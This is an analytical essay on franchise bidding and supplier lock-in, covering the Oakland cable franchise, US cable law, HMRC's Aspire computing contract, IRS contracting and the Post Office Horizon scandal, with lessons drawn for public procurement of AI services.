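As conditions change after the award, a fixed price drifts away from costs, while a price that follows costs requires auditors. The company may keep to the letter of the contract while it lets the service deteriorate. The city can threaten to cancel, but officials usually prefer to compromise because cancelling would bring lawsuits and interrupted service, and they would have to admit that they chose badly. A bidder that expects this can promise more than it can deliver, win, and ask for easier terms later. Political skill may also help it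 more than skill at laying cable. In an example from the MIT notes, Andersen Consulting won the contract for Britain's National Insurance records computer system with a bid little more than a third of its rival's, and it delivered the system two years late.

Short contracts would limit this damage if rivals could compete on equal terms at each renewal. Williamson doubted that they could, because the incumbent already has wires in the ground. Posner's rule for selling the network would still leave the price open to dispute. An incumbent could inflate the original cost by buying equipment from an affiliate at a high price, and the two sides could argue about depreciation. The rule also sets only a maximum price, since the successor doesn't have to buy. If the depreciated cost is $10 million but the equipment would fetch only $1 million elsewhere, the two companies have a $9 million range to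 bargain over.

The incumbent's other advantage is its staff. They know the quirks of the equipment and how to work with one another. They also have informal understandings with their employer about promotion and job security, which they may not trust a new owner to honor. A rival therefore has to pay extra to win the staff over or train new people. By the time of renewal, the auction with many bidders has become a negotiation with one company, a change Williamson called the "fundamental transformation".

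Bidders may foresee the advantage and compete it away by offering a lower price at the start. Williamson accepted that some would. But customers would then pay too little in the early years and too much later, and the bidders would be gambling on how the city would treat them at renewal.

To prevent all this, a city would need auditors, quality inspectors and arbitrators, who together would be much like a regulatory commission. American cities had already faced similar problems with gas, water and streetcars. The legal historian George Priest, whose work Crocker and Masten summarize, found that nineteenth-century franchises often ran for 20 to 30 years and limited prices. Cities first tried to fix the problems with more detailed contracts, then gave up and let council committees or arbitration boards set the terms as they went along.

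Williamson thought franchise bidding could work where equipment is easy to move or the government owns the fixed part. His examples were local airlines and possibly postal delivery. The government could own the terminals and post offices, and a company that lost the franchise could sell its planes or trucks secondhand.

### What happened in Oakland

Williamson tested his argument on Oakland, California, which had tried to run a careful competition. City staff spent ten months talking to companies and community groups before asking for bids in April 1970. The franchise would last 15 years and was formally nonexclusive, so the winner would have a monopoly in practice but not by law. The city could inspect the company's records, fine it for delays and buy the system.

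The city asked for a network with two cables. One would carry a basic service, mostly local channels with better reception. The other would carry additional programming, which the city left largely undefined. Companies bid only on the monthly price of the basic service, and the city would negotiate the rest later.

Focus Cable, a local minority-owned company, bid $1.70. Cablecom-General bid $3.48, and TelePrompTer, the country's largest cable operator, bid $5.95. Focus had already lost the partner whose experience had qualified it to bid. Two weeks later, TelePrompTer offered to finance Focus at Focus's bid price, which was less than a third of TelePrompTer's own. In return, TelePrompTer got the right to buy 80 percent of Focus for $8,000. Oakland awarded Focus the franchise in November 1970.

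In March 1971, Focus asked to charge another $4.45 for the additional programming, and Oakland agreed the next day. Construction then fell behind schedule. Fewer households signed up than Focus had expected, and its total cost estimate rose from $11.8 million to $21.4 million. City staff thought $18.7 million was closer. They suspected that Focus was paying too much for equipment, possibly to TelePrompTer, but they couldn't prove it, and the city had no one able to carry out the audit it was entitled to.

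Focus asked for new terms. The staff considered holding it to the contract, inviting other companies to bid or taking over the system. They expected litigation and endless complaints if they insisted on the contract, and they doubted that another company would offer as much. In May 1974 the city agreed to most of what Focus wanted.

| | 1970 franchise | 1974 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two working cables | One working cable, with more capacity only if it would earn a 10 percent return |
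| Channels with the extended service | 38 | 30 |
| Completion | December 1973 | Later schedule |
| Penalty for delay | $750 a day until completion | $250 a day until the city changed the terms, $36,000 in total |
| Monthly charge for an extra basic outlet | $0.34 | $1.70 |

Under the original terms, the penalty would have been at least 20 times as large and might have bankrupted the company. The city did get an extra $25,000 a year in minimum franchise fees.

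By November 1974, Focus had 11,131 subscribers. The price that had decided the auction applied to only 7 percent of them, because the other 93 percent took the extended service at $6.15 a month.

Williamson acknowledged that Oakland had more trouble than most cities. He also couldn't establish that Focus had planned to renegotiate from the start, since high inflation explained part of the extra cost. The case shows that the problems he predicted can occur even when a city prepares well, but other evidence is needed to judge how common they are.

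### How often incumbents lost, and how they behaved

The economist Mark Zupan provided some of that evidence in 1989 in *The Efficacy of Franchise Bidding Schemes in the Case of Cable Television*, which used survey data from 66 cable systems. According to Crocker and Masten, he found lower prices where more companies had bid and higher prices where cities had demanded extras such as free connections for public buildings. Companies seldom went back on their promises, and when they asked to renegotiate, it was usually because of unforeseen events.

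Zupan then looked at renewals. If incumbents exploit their position, a city that renews a franchise should get worse terms than a city that awards a new one at about the same time. In *Cable Franchise Renewals*, he compared 59 renewals with 66 new franchises on six terms. Only the number of channels and the price of the leading pay service differed significantly. He suggested that incumbents hold back because they care about their reputations in other cities, and because cities can impose penalties or take over the system.

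But incumbents almost never lost. Of 3,516 communities that made a renewal decision, only seven, or about one in 500, replaced their supplier. Odds that low gave rivals little reason to spend money on a bid, and without rivals a city has trouble finding out whether it could get a better deal. Incumbents may have been renewed because they served customers well, and the threat of replacement can improve service even if cities rarely carry it out.

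Robin Prager's studies were also fairly reassuring. She examined 92 Massachusetts communities that awarded franchises between 1973 and 1981. Most had attracted adequate competition, and construction times, quality and price increases were generally reasonable. She then surveyed officials in 221 communities across the country for *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets* (1990). Competition for the franchise led companies to break some promises, but not severely. Officials were more satisfied with large companies that operated many systems, which fits the argument about reputation. They were also more satisfied where the franchise was awarded without competition, perhaps because those companies had made fewer extravagant promises.

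Crocker and Masten point out that these studies don't compare franchise bidding with the alternative, a regulated monopoly, so whether their results are "favorable" is partly a matter of judgment. More than 20 percent of the communities in Prager's national survey reported major disputes, delays, poor quality or other problems. Zupan's test has a similar weakness, because renewals and new franchises could look alike if both were bad deals. The studies suggest Oakland was an extreme case, but they don't show that cities could easily change suppliers.

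### Whether cable needed to be a monopoly

The economist Thomas Hazlett thought cities had created the monopoly they said they were controlling. His *"Natural Monopoly" as a Justification for Legal Monopoly in CATV* noted that at least 4,826 cable systems operated in the United States in 1982, but researchers had identified only 93 communities with overlapping franchises. He saw franchising as a way to take money from cable customers and give it to groups with influence at city hall. A city that promised to keep rivals out could demand more from the bidders, including public-access studios, fees, and shares for well-connected residents.

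Some of the promises were extravagant. The company that won Sacramento's franchise in 1982 had offered to plant 20,000 trees, and the franchise proved unworkable. In Milwaukee, the winner promised 108 channels. Seven months after the award, the city let it build 54, and the basic package went from 61 channels for $4.95 to 35 channels for $11.95. In *Wiring the Constitution for Cable*, Hazlett found that companies had renegotiated their franchises in 21 of the 30 largest television markets, in eight of them before wiring a single home.

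That is a much worse record than Prager and Zupan found. The largest cities had the most valuable franchises and probably attracted the most reckless bids, while Prager's national survey covered a wider range of places. Hazlett's count also doesn't separate companies that lied from those that made bad forecasts.

Hazlett's case against the monopoly itself depends on what a second network would cost. Consultants hired by Sacramento forecast annual costs of $59.8 million for one company and $74.1 million for two competing ones, a difference of 24 percent. They also expected two companies together to sign up 50 percent of homes instead of 45 percent, so the cost per subscriber would rise by only about 11 percent. The figures in the MIT notes are less favorable to competition. The average cost per subscriber rises from $8 to $14 when the share of homes that subscribe falls from 80 to 40 percent,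 which is roughly what each company would face if two split a street's subscribers evenly.

Prices were nevertheless lower where a second company had built a network. In July 2001, cable cost an average of $34.03 a month in such places, 8 percent less than the $37.13 average in areas without effective competition. *Cable TV Franchises as Barriers to Video Competition* (Hazlett 2007) cites a federal estimate of about 15 percent. Companies may have chosen to enter places that were cheaper to serve, so competition may not explain the whole gap. Hazlett also had a stake in the dispute. He had been an expert witness in cable lawsuits, and AT&T, which wanted to enter the television business, funded the 2007 study. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a second cable network must leave customers worse off.

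A would-be competitor sued Sacramento, and in 1987 a federal jury found that cable was not a natural monopoly there and that officials had used the idea as a "sham" to justify a single franchise. Sacramento opened its market, and the incumbent cut its prices.

Some cities kept rivals out without granting exclusive franchises. According to City Journal's *The Case for Cable Competition*, the New York State constitution forbade such franchises, but New York City gave the existing companies de facto monopolies by ignoring competitors' applications. When a company called Urban wired part of the Bronx anyway in 1989, officials forced it to tear out its wires.

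### The Cable Acts of 1984 and 1992

The Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 made incumbents harder to remove. To refuse a renewal, a city had to show that the company had violated its franchise and had to give it a chance to fix the problem first, according to a textbook quoted in *Contestable Licensing* (Neeman and Orosel, 2004). A city could not refuse just because another company had made a better offer. Zupan's count of seven replacements covers the 1980s, so the law probably explains part of why the number is so low.

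The procedure also favored negotiation with the existing company. Either side could start a formal renewal process during a six-month window that opened three years before the franchise expired, or they could negotiate informally at any time, according to FindLaw's *Cable Franchise Renewal and Local Right of Way Management*. FindLaw warns cities to expect "a war of attrition". The San Francisco Bay Guardian reported that Oakland later spent three and a half years on a tentative agreement with Comcast, which then voided it and sued over a city labor ordinance.

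The same Act took away most cities' power to regulate cable prices. A city could no longer enforce a low price or easily replace a company that charged a high one. Prices rose sharply from 1986 to 1991. Companies also added channels, but the Justice Department estimated that quality-adjusted prices still rose 18 to 23 percent.

In 1992, Congress restored price regulation and barred cities from granting exclusive franchises or unreasonably refusing to license a second company. Most cable monopolies remained, but only de facto. By the mid-2000s, only about 4 percent of American homes could choose between two cable companies. Brito and Ellig (2006), in *Video Killed the Franchise Star*, blame the franchising process, including the long wait for approval and state "level playing field" laws. These laws required a newcomer to accept terms at least as burdensome as the incumbent's, although the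 incumbent had often built its network over many years without a rival. The telephone company Ameritech, which entered the cable business in the late 1990s, avoided Illinois because of its law.

Franchises can also continue after they expire. WaveDivision's nonexclusive franchise with Marion County, Oregon, ended in December 2022. The company continued month to month, and in November 2025 county staff sought approval for a new agreement through October 2035, according to Marion County's *Franchise Agreement with WaveDivision for Cable Television Services* (2025).

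### The arithmetic of a re-tender

An incumbent can win a fair re-tender even when a rival charges less. Suppose the incumbent charges 100 a year and a challenger offers the same service for 90, but the buyer would have to spend 60 to move. If the new contract lasts T years, the true annual cost of the challenger is

90 + 60 / T

| Length of contract | Incumbent, per year | Challenger, per year | Winner |
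|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 100 | 110 | Incumbent |
| 5 years | 100 | 102 | Incumbent |
| 6 years | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 10 years | 100 | 96 | Challenger |

The challenger saves the buyer 10 a year, so the buyer needs six years to recover the cost of moving. The incumbent can work this out too, so in a competition for a five-year contract it could raise its price to just under 102 a year and still win, though the challenger charges almost 12 less.

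A longer contract gives the challenger a better chance, but it commits the buyer for longer. Suppose the buyer switches on a ten-year contract, and after three years another company offers the service for 70. Staying for the last seven years would cost 630, while moving again would cost 550, including another 60 for the move. Without a break clause, the buyer would lose the saving of 80. The risk is greater with AI models because they lose their value quickly.

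The gain from a long contract is also smaller than it looks, because the buyer pays for the move now and saves later. At a discount rate of 10 percent, ten years of savings are worth about 61 today, barely more than the 60 the move costs.

### Remedies for the incumbent's advantage

The government can own the parts that are expensive to replace. If this reduced the cost of switching suppliers from 60 to 20, the challenger would cost 94 a year over five years and would win. A city could own the cables and hire a company to run them. A tax authority that uses AI could own its data, its test cases and the software that feeds returns to the model. But the authority would not gain the supplier's know-how by owning these things, and it would need staff who understood them.

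A weaker version leaves the assets with the supplier but requires it to sell them when the franchise ends. Many Midwestern cities included a transfer at "fair market value" in their cable franchises, according to *Essays in cable television*. Cities rarely replaced a franchisee, so few of these clauses can have been properly tested. But transfers can go smoothly, and Dnes cites the example of Britain's commercial television franchises, which changed hands in 1967, 1980 and 1991.

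Another remedy is for the buyer to pay for the transition separately and leave it out when comparing bids. Britain's tax authority tried this with its computing contract. The challenger in the example would then win with a bid of 90 against 100. The buyer would still spend 10 more over five years than if it had stayed with the incumbent, but it would show other companies that they can win, which might bring lower bids next time.

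The buyer could also handicap the incumbent, for example by treating its bid as 10 percent higher than it is. To beat the challenger's 102 a year over five years, the incumbent would then have to bid below about 92.7. If it has been making a large profit, it will probably cut its price, and the buyer will save money without switching suppliers. If it can't go below 100, it will lose, and the buyer will pay 2 a year more than necessary.

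Handicapping the incumbent can also discourage investment. A company that expects to lose its franchise and hand its network to a rival has little reason to improve the network in the last few years. In that case, a preference for the incumbent might be better. A handicap makes more sense when the incumbent's advantage comes from know-how that a rival can't acquire. In 1988, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole used a model of two successive auctions to show that treating bidders unequally in the second auction can improve efficiency, because it changes how much the first winner invests.

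Neeman and Orosel prefer equal treatment, but without fixed terms. Under their scheme, a rival may bid for the license at any time, the incumbent may respond, and the higher bid wins. If the bids are equal, the regulator keeps an incumbent that has provided good service and replaces one that has not. A company that plans to provide good service expects to keep the license longer, so it can bid more. Unlike Demsetz, they would award the license for a lump sum, because a company that wins by promising low prices may cut quality afterward. The regulator would control prices separately.

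The scheme is designed for services whose quality everyone can see but nobody can prove in court, which may include much of what an AI model does. But the basic economic model assumes that all firms have the same technology and that a new winner pays nothing to set up. If switching suppliers costs 60, a bad incumbent can still outbid a better rival unless the buyer has first lowered that cost.

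## Tax computing: Britain's Aspire contract and the IRS

Britain's tax authority replaced its main computing contractor, something American cities almost never did with their cable companies. In 2004 the Inland Revenue re-tendered the contract and moved it from the American firm EDS to the French firm Capgemini without serious disruption to tax collection. In 2009 the Inland Revenue's successor, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gave up much of its bargaining power over Capgemini by granting the firm and its subcontractors exclusive contractual rights to the work.

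### The EDS contract

In 1994 the Inland Revenue hired Electronic Data Systems (EDS) under a ten-year contract worth £1 billion before inflation and any growth in the work. Two years later the forecast had risen to £1.6 billion. Much of the increase came from self-assessment, under which taxpayers calculate their own bills. A spokesman called the complaints "a fuss over nothing", according to Accountancy Age's *Revenue rejects EDS cost claims* (1996), but the final bill was £2.5 billion.

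The contract had no fixed price, because tax policy was bound to change over ten years. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, warned in *Inland Revenue/EDS Strategic Partnership* (2000) that the contract's efficiency incentives might not keep pace with the market. By then, new work made up more than a quarter of the spending the office expected over the ten years.

The department had also moved 2,074 of its staff to EDS. It kept only a small team of specialists to check the company's proposals, according to Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament. By 2000 it was short of project managers and technical experts. It also left managers in the same jobs so long that they risked becoming too familiar with EDS's staff, according to Public Finance's *NAO warns Inland Revenue off working too closely with EDS* (2000). Both problems made regulatory capture more likely.

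### Paying other companies to compete

The department began planning for the end of the contract in 1998, six years ahead. Its lawyers advised that rivals could challenge an extension, so it needed to hold a competition, but other companies saw little chance of beating such a well-established incumbent. The National Audit Office's *ASPIRE* (2006) describes how officials changed those companies' minds.

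They first had to decide how many contracts to offer. They estimated that one lead supplier would cost about £3.8 billion over ten years, while separate contracts would cost £4.2 billion to £4.3 billion. They therefore kept a single main contract, called Aspire.

The department then offered to pay the transition costs that only a new supplier would face, and to ignore them when it compared bids. The offer was an important factor in Capgemini's decision to bid. The department also helped pay for trial design studies, because officials already knew what EDS could do but had no experience of its rivals. It agreed to cover some of the losing finalist's costs, so that nobody would suspect it of keeping a second bidder only to put pressure on EDS.

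Procurement and transition together cost £75 million, about 2 percent of the contract's expected value.

| Cost | £ million |
|---|---|
| Bidders' design studies and tender costs | 7.7 |
| Losing finalist's checks on the department's systems | 0.9 |
| Department's own procurement costs and advisers | 18.9 |
| Capgemini's transition costs | 37.6 |
| Help from the outgoing suppliers | 5.7 |
| Government's own transition costs and consultants | 4.2 |
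| Total | 75.0 |

Four groups responded, and two remained until the end. Capgemini, with Fujitsu as its partner, bid £2.83 billion. An alliance of EDS and Accenture, which ran the separate National Insurance system, bid £2.80 billion. Both bids were more than 20 percent below the department's own cost estimate. The department chose Capgemini because it considered its technical offer much better.

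Counting transition costs would have made Capgemini about £65 million more expensive than its rival, instead of £32 million. The difference would still have been only a little over 2 percent, so ignoring those costs probably didn't decide the award. The offer to pay them mattered earlier, when it persuaded a serious challenger to take part.

### Why the handover worked

Capgemini took over in July 2004 after a six-month transition. EDS kept about 250 systems running in the meantime, and the auditors found no major disruption.

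Two years earlier, the department had negotiated exit clauses that obliged EDS to help its successor. EDS also wanted to protect its reputation. Most importantly, about 96 percent of its 2,928 staff on the contract joined Capgemini and went on doing the same work. British employment rules protected their terms when they moved, and EDS agreed to fill a £65 million gap in their pensions. The transfer went against Williamson's expectation that an incumbent's staff would be an obstacle for rivals.

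The National Insurance system was harder to move. Accenture owned the system's intellectual property, and the department had to pay £14 million for the right to keep using it. The department had little in-house knowledge of the technology, and Accenture's staff were less willing to change employers. Capgemini's first attempt to move the system to new equipment failed, and it then hired Accenture as a subcontractor. The system was not fully operational until November 2005, almost a year late. A tax authority that wanted to replace a frontier lab would probably have similar trouble, since the lab would keep its model and most of its engineers.

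The auditors thought the department may have paid too much for the transition. It agreed on Capgemini's costs after awarding the contract, when it no longer had a rival bidder, and it let Capgemini earn a 15.5 percent profit margin on them. Only one of the 15 officials who ran the procurement stayed to manage the contract. The department also planned to reduce its own share of the combined computing workforce from 30 percent to closer to 20 percent.

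### How £4.1 billion became £10.4 billion

Aspire cost £539 million in its first year instead of the forecast £384 million, mainly because the department more than doubled its spending on projects. By 2014 the expected total was £10.4 billion, compared with the £4.1 billion that officials had used to evaluate Capgemini's bid, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014). These figures are in 2013–14 prices, which partly explains why £4.1 billion is higher than the original bid.

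| Source of spending, 2004 to 2017 | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Figure used to evaluate the bid | 4.1 |
| Merging the computing of the Inland Revenue and HM Customs and Excise | 1.0 |
| More projects and a wider range of services | 3.0 |
| Three-year extension, from 2014 to 2017 | 2.3 |
| Total | 10.4 |

Part of the extra £6.3 billion paid for combining the systems of the two departments, which merged in 2005, and for three more years of service. Any supplier would have charged for these, so the total is not a measure of overcharging. But the remaining £3.0 billion is still 73 percent of the figure in the bid evaluation, and HMRC bought this work without asking other companies for prices. After 2004 it didn't put any significant part of the contract out to competition, although some comparisons showed that it was paying above market rates. HMRC said that technical constraints, urgent changes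 in tax law and, at times, the contract itself had prevented it from doing so.

By March 2014 the main suppliers had earned £1.2 billion in profit, more than double what the department's financial model had predicted. Most of the increase came from the larger volume of work. The average margin of 16 percent was also higher than predicted, though HMRC believed it was comparable with the rest of the industry.

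The service was reliable. Between 2007–08 and 2013–14, the working time each full-time employee lost to computer failures fell from 2,736 minutes a year to 387. From 2008 on, 95 percent of major projects went live without a high-priority incident. But HMRC and Capgemini changed the agreed scope, schedule or budget of more than 80 percent of projects, which made it very difficult to hold the suppliers to account. In this case, lock-in harmed HMRC through higher prices and weaker control more than through failures that taxpayers would notice.

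### Open books, benchmarks and shared profits

The original contract had three clauses to control costs. The first, open-book accounting, let the buyer inspect what the supplier spent and earned. The UK government's *Schedule 15 (Financial Reports and Audit Rights)* (2025), a model for current contracts, requires a supplier to report its annual profit, explain how it allocates overheads and state how much it has set aside for each risk. The second clause, benchmarking, compared the supplier's prices with those of other companies. The third, profit sharing, returned part of any profit above an agreed level to the buyer.

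Under Aspire, HMRC was entitled to half of any profit above a target margin of about 12.3 percent. If the suppliers billed £800 million in a year and earned 16 percent, their profit would be £128 million. The target profit would be £98.4 million, so HMRC would get back half of the £29.6 million above that, or £14.8 million.

The clause did not limit profits that grew along with the work. In the first year, Capgemini was likely to earn £53.9 million in profit instead of the £38 million it had projected, because the department ordered more work than expected. The margin was still 10 percent, so the department was unlikely to get anything back.

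Under pressure to meet successive budget settlements, HMRC also gave up some of its rights in return for savings the suppliers offered. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) lists the terms.

| Negotiation | What HMRC gained | What HMRC conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Savings | Its right to withdraw services from Aspire, and a three-year extension |
| 2009 | Savings | Exclusivity for Capgemini and its subcontractors, no benchmarking until 2011, some of its profit share, and a minimum level of spending |
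| 2011–12 | Savings, and a limited right to withdraw services and hold competitions | More of its profit share, and continued exclusivity for Fujitsu's services |

HMRC estimated that it had negotiated savings of £750 million by March 2014. The profit share it gave up, half of any profit above 12.3 percent, would have been worth much less, roughly £150 million over the period if the original target had applied throughout. But HMRC calculated the savings partly from projections it had agreed with the suppliers during the same negotiations. It had also given up the benchmarks and competitions that could have shown whether a larger saving was possible.

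Even the rights that HMRC kept were hard to use, because between 2004 and 2012 it depended too heavily on its suppliers' technical knowledge. A supplier's accounts might show that a change to the tax system took 5,000 hours of work, but it takes an experienced engineer to judge whether 2,500 would have been enough, or whether the department needed the change at all. Benchmarking also requires someone who can tell whether two services are comparable. And a threat to move work elsewhere is not very convincing when the buyer doesn't know how the systems fit together.

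Besides lacking expertise, HMRC officials had a strong incentive to accept money now and leave the consequences to their successors, because they had to find savings every year within a contract that lasted more than a decade. Other parts of the British government had weaker rights to begin with. According to Local Government Lawyer's *National Audit Office urges greater use of open-book accounting data*, the auditors found that open-book data was available in only 31 percent of contracts, and departments didn't always receive it.

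### The exit from Aspire

The government turned against large, long-term computing contracts in 2010, and in 2014 it introduced a presumption against extending them. HMRC made slow progress. By July 2014 it had held competitions for just 14 contracts outside Aspire, worth 3 percent of Aspire's annual cost. Capgemini agreed in principle in January 2012 to let HMRC manage Fujitsu and Accenture directly, but the change took another three years. In January 2015 a parliamentary committee concluded that suppliers had "outmanoeuvred" HMRC at key moments.

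A month earlier, Capgemini had accepted a nonbinding plan to end all Aspire services by June 2017. Then the Department for Work and Pensions announced it would extend a contract with its own computing supplier. Capgemini argued that government policy had changed and demanded extensions as a condition of handing over other services early. HMRC eventually agreed to leave five services with Capgemini and Fujitsu until 2020, without holding a competition. These included older tax applications and analysis of HMRC's central data store, work in which AI could play a large part. HMRC planned to bring eight other services in-house and hold competitions for five more.

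HMRC expected the compromise to have a smaller net benefit than its earlier plan, which would have brought more work in-house. It put the net benefit of the earlier plan at £565 million in present-value terms, compared with £233 million to £374 million for the new one. Most of the difference came from paying the suppliers' overheads and profit margins for longer.

HMRC still had a reasonable argument for continuity. It collected more than £500 billion a year, so a failure that reduced receipts by 0.1 percent would have cost over £500 million. Any supplier of a system this important has an advantage in negotiations, because the buyer will pay a lot to avoid even a small risk of disruption.

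HMRC budgeted up to £700 million to replace Aspire. This was over nine times the cost of the 2004 procurement and transition, but the sums are not directly comparable because the later one included buying back assets, building up in-house services and a large allowance for overruns. HMRC expected to save around £200 million a year by 2020–21, about three quarters of it from removing or reducing suppliers' overheads and margins.

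HMRC also had to rebuild the expertise that the Inland Revenue had begun transferring in 1994. It created a government-owned company that could offer Capgemini's staff higher basic pay than the civil service, and 228 staff and contractors moved there in December 2015. The following spring, a review found that HMRC's computing staff were, on average, not yet competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required.

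### Bridge contracts and missing exit plans at the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, also has trouble with contracts being extended without competition. It often uses these extensions, called bridge contracts, to continue a service until it can award a new contract. If the old contract is about to expire and the agency can't do without the service, the supplier has little reason to offer a low price.

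*IRS overpays for noncompetitive bridge contracts* (Cohn, September 2026) reported that the IRS spends billions of dollars on information technology through bridge contracts but doesn't adequately track them. The agency's efforts to scan paper records show how such a contract can arise. The IRS started planning pilots in 2021 but had no full-scale contracts by the 2025 tax filing season. After some interim measures, it awarded a bridge order without full competition, according to FedScoop. The Inland Revenue had avoided this problem in 2004 by starting work on its re-tender six years early.

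The IRS is also poorly prepared to leave its cloud suppliers. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's watchdog, tried to review the contracts for 61 cloud systems. TIGTA's *Cloud-Managed Contracts Were Missing Specific Elements of an Exit Strategy* (2026) reports that the IRS couldn't find 19 of the contracts. Of the other 42, seven didn't mention an exit strategy, and 35 covered it only partly. Federal guidance recommends that agencies plan for problems such as a supplier's bankruptcy or poor performance, and make sure they can recover their data in a usable format. One contract required the supplier to return data securely but didn't require that the IRS be able to use it.

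The audit examined paperwork, so it doesn't show how hard any of these systems would be to replace. A standard service may be easy to leave even under a badly written contract. But an agency can't strengthen the exit clauses in a contract it can't find, and the EDS handover went smoothly partly because the Inland Revenue had strengthened its exit clauses two years in advance.

The IRS has also lost many of the people who could manage a change of supplier. During the second Trump administration, 29 percent of its computing staff left through workforce cuts, and the agency reassigned another 13 percent against their will, according to FedScoop's *IRS IT department has shrunk 42% under Trump*. Heckman (2026) reported in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* that TIGTA found the agency had lost many experienced employees in the wider cuts, though total staffing remained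 in line with historical levels. When the Inland Revenue gave up its computing staff, they kept working on its systems for EDS, whereas many of the people who left the IRS probably took their knowledge with them.

The IRS also does not always look for alternatives before it buys. It skipped market research in its hurry to deploy a procurement hub, a platform for tracking costs, according to Bracken (2026), in *Watchdog*.

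The IRS has some power over its contractors. By March 2026 it had canceled 167 contracts under the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that gave it extra funding, according to the audit *Snapshot* (2026). But although an agency can cancel a consulting contract without a replacement, it needs one before it can drop the system that processes tax returns.

The IRS would struggle to tell whether one AI or data company was becoming as important to it as Capgemini was to HMRC. Its procurement office cannot readily identify which contracts give outside organizations access to taxpayer data, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA*. An AI company could therefore become the agency's exclusive supplier in practice through a series of small purchases before anyone there had added them up.

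## The Post Office and Fujitsu: when the supplier holds the evidence

The British Post Office's dependence on Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, helped send innocent people to prison, whereas HMRC's dependence on its computing supplier mainly cost money. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu's British subsidiary supplied and ran. Faults in Horizon sometimes made a branch look short of money. The Post Office demanded the money from the person who ran the branch. It prosecuted many who couldn't explain the loss, while Fujitsu held most of the records that might have cleared them.

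Fujitsu ran Horizon under a contract signed in July 1999. It never had exclusivity by law, but it later became the exclusive supplier in practice because no other company could easily take over the system.

### Convictions, deaths and compensation

Subpostmasters, who are self-employed, run most British post offices, and many also have a shop on the premises. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in 2025. The volume covers the harm subpostmasters suffered and their compensation.

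Williams estimated that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Irish Times' *UK Post Office scandal report finds dozens contemplated suicide over their experiences* (2025). Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves as a result, and at least 59 people contemplated suicide, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Many others never went to court but lost savings or businesses. Parliament overturned most of the convictions by legislation in 2024.

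The Post Office and the government have run four compensation schemes. The largest is for people without convictions, and the Post Office counted 12,463 eligible claims by the scheme's January 2026 deadline. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 87 percent of claims had been settled and payments had passed £1.7 billion.

### How Horizon could invent a shortfall

Horizon kept a running total of the cash that a branch should have:

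Expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

If the subpostmaster counted less than this, the branch had a shortfall. The cause could be theft, a mistake at the counter, or an error in the software.

In October 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a delivery of £8,000. The screen seemed to freeze, so the subpostmaster pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Expected cash rose by £32,000 although only £8,000 had arrived, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu later found 112 cases of the same fault, dating back to 2010.

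This error was fairly easy to spot, because another record showed the Post Office had sent only £8,000. An odd sum missing among hundreds of stamp sales and pension payments was much harder to trace. The subpostmaster would need the full transaction data, a list of known faults, and a record of any changes Fujitsu's staff had made.

| Record | Subpostmaster | Post Office | Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|---|
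| Recent branch transactions | Could print reports for 42 days, later 60 | Could see them | Could see them |
| Archived transaction data | No direct access | Could request extracts, within a yearly allowance | Held the archive |
| Log of known errors | No access | Could ask Fujitsu for entries | Wrote and held the log |
| Changes by Fujitsu's staff to branch data | No access | Depended on Fujitsu to report them | Kept incomplete records |

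The contract let the Post Office request archived data 720 times a year at no extra charge, and Fujitsu could bill it for any further requests. The Post Office now has more than 11,500 branches, and it had more when most of the prosecutions took place. Even at its current size, the allowance would cover about one request a year for every 16 branches. Investigators therefore had a financial reason to limit their requests, and an accused subpostmaster had no right to make one.

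### From a disputed balance to a conviction

The trouble usually began when a subpostmaster balanced the accounts and found a shortfall. From 2005, subpostmasters had to pay the shortfall or accept it as a debt before the branch could move into the next trading period. Horizon offered no way to dispute the figure on screen. Subpostmasters could ring a helpline, but many later testified that the staff told them nobody else was having problems. An independent engineer with access to the error log at this stage would have matched some shortfalls to known faults before they became debts.

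The Post Office then asked for the money. Its contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office pursued them for almost any shortfall they couldn't explain. Some borrowed from relatives or remortgaged their homes. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong so they could open the next morning. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting, even if the shortfall had never existed. A right to freeze the debt while someone independent examined the records would have removed the pressure to sign.

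If the losses continued, the Post Office had its auditors count the cash, suspended the subpostmaster and sent in its own investigators. In England and Wales it usually brought the prosecution too, so the supposed victim decided which evidence to collect. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had repeatedly failed to obtain the archived data or to disclose problems with Horizon, and that the prosecutions were "an affront to the conscience of the court". An outside investigator could at least have asked whether any money had really disappeared, even though the data would not have identified the bug every time.

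Many defendants pleaded guilty without seeing the data. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, was charged with theft over a shortfall of about £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge. Its investigator had found no evidence of theft. Her lawyers could have given her very different advice if they had seen his report and Fujitsu's error log.

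Defendants who went to trial faced a legal presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong input data. The repeal was also meant to save time, since a trial may involve thousands of routine phone and bank records, and prosecutors would no longer have to prove that every machine worked. But Horizon's errors were often invisible to the user, and the evidence of faults that a subpostmaster needed to challenge the presumption was held by Fujitsu.

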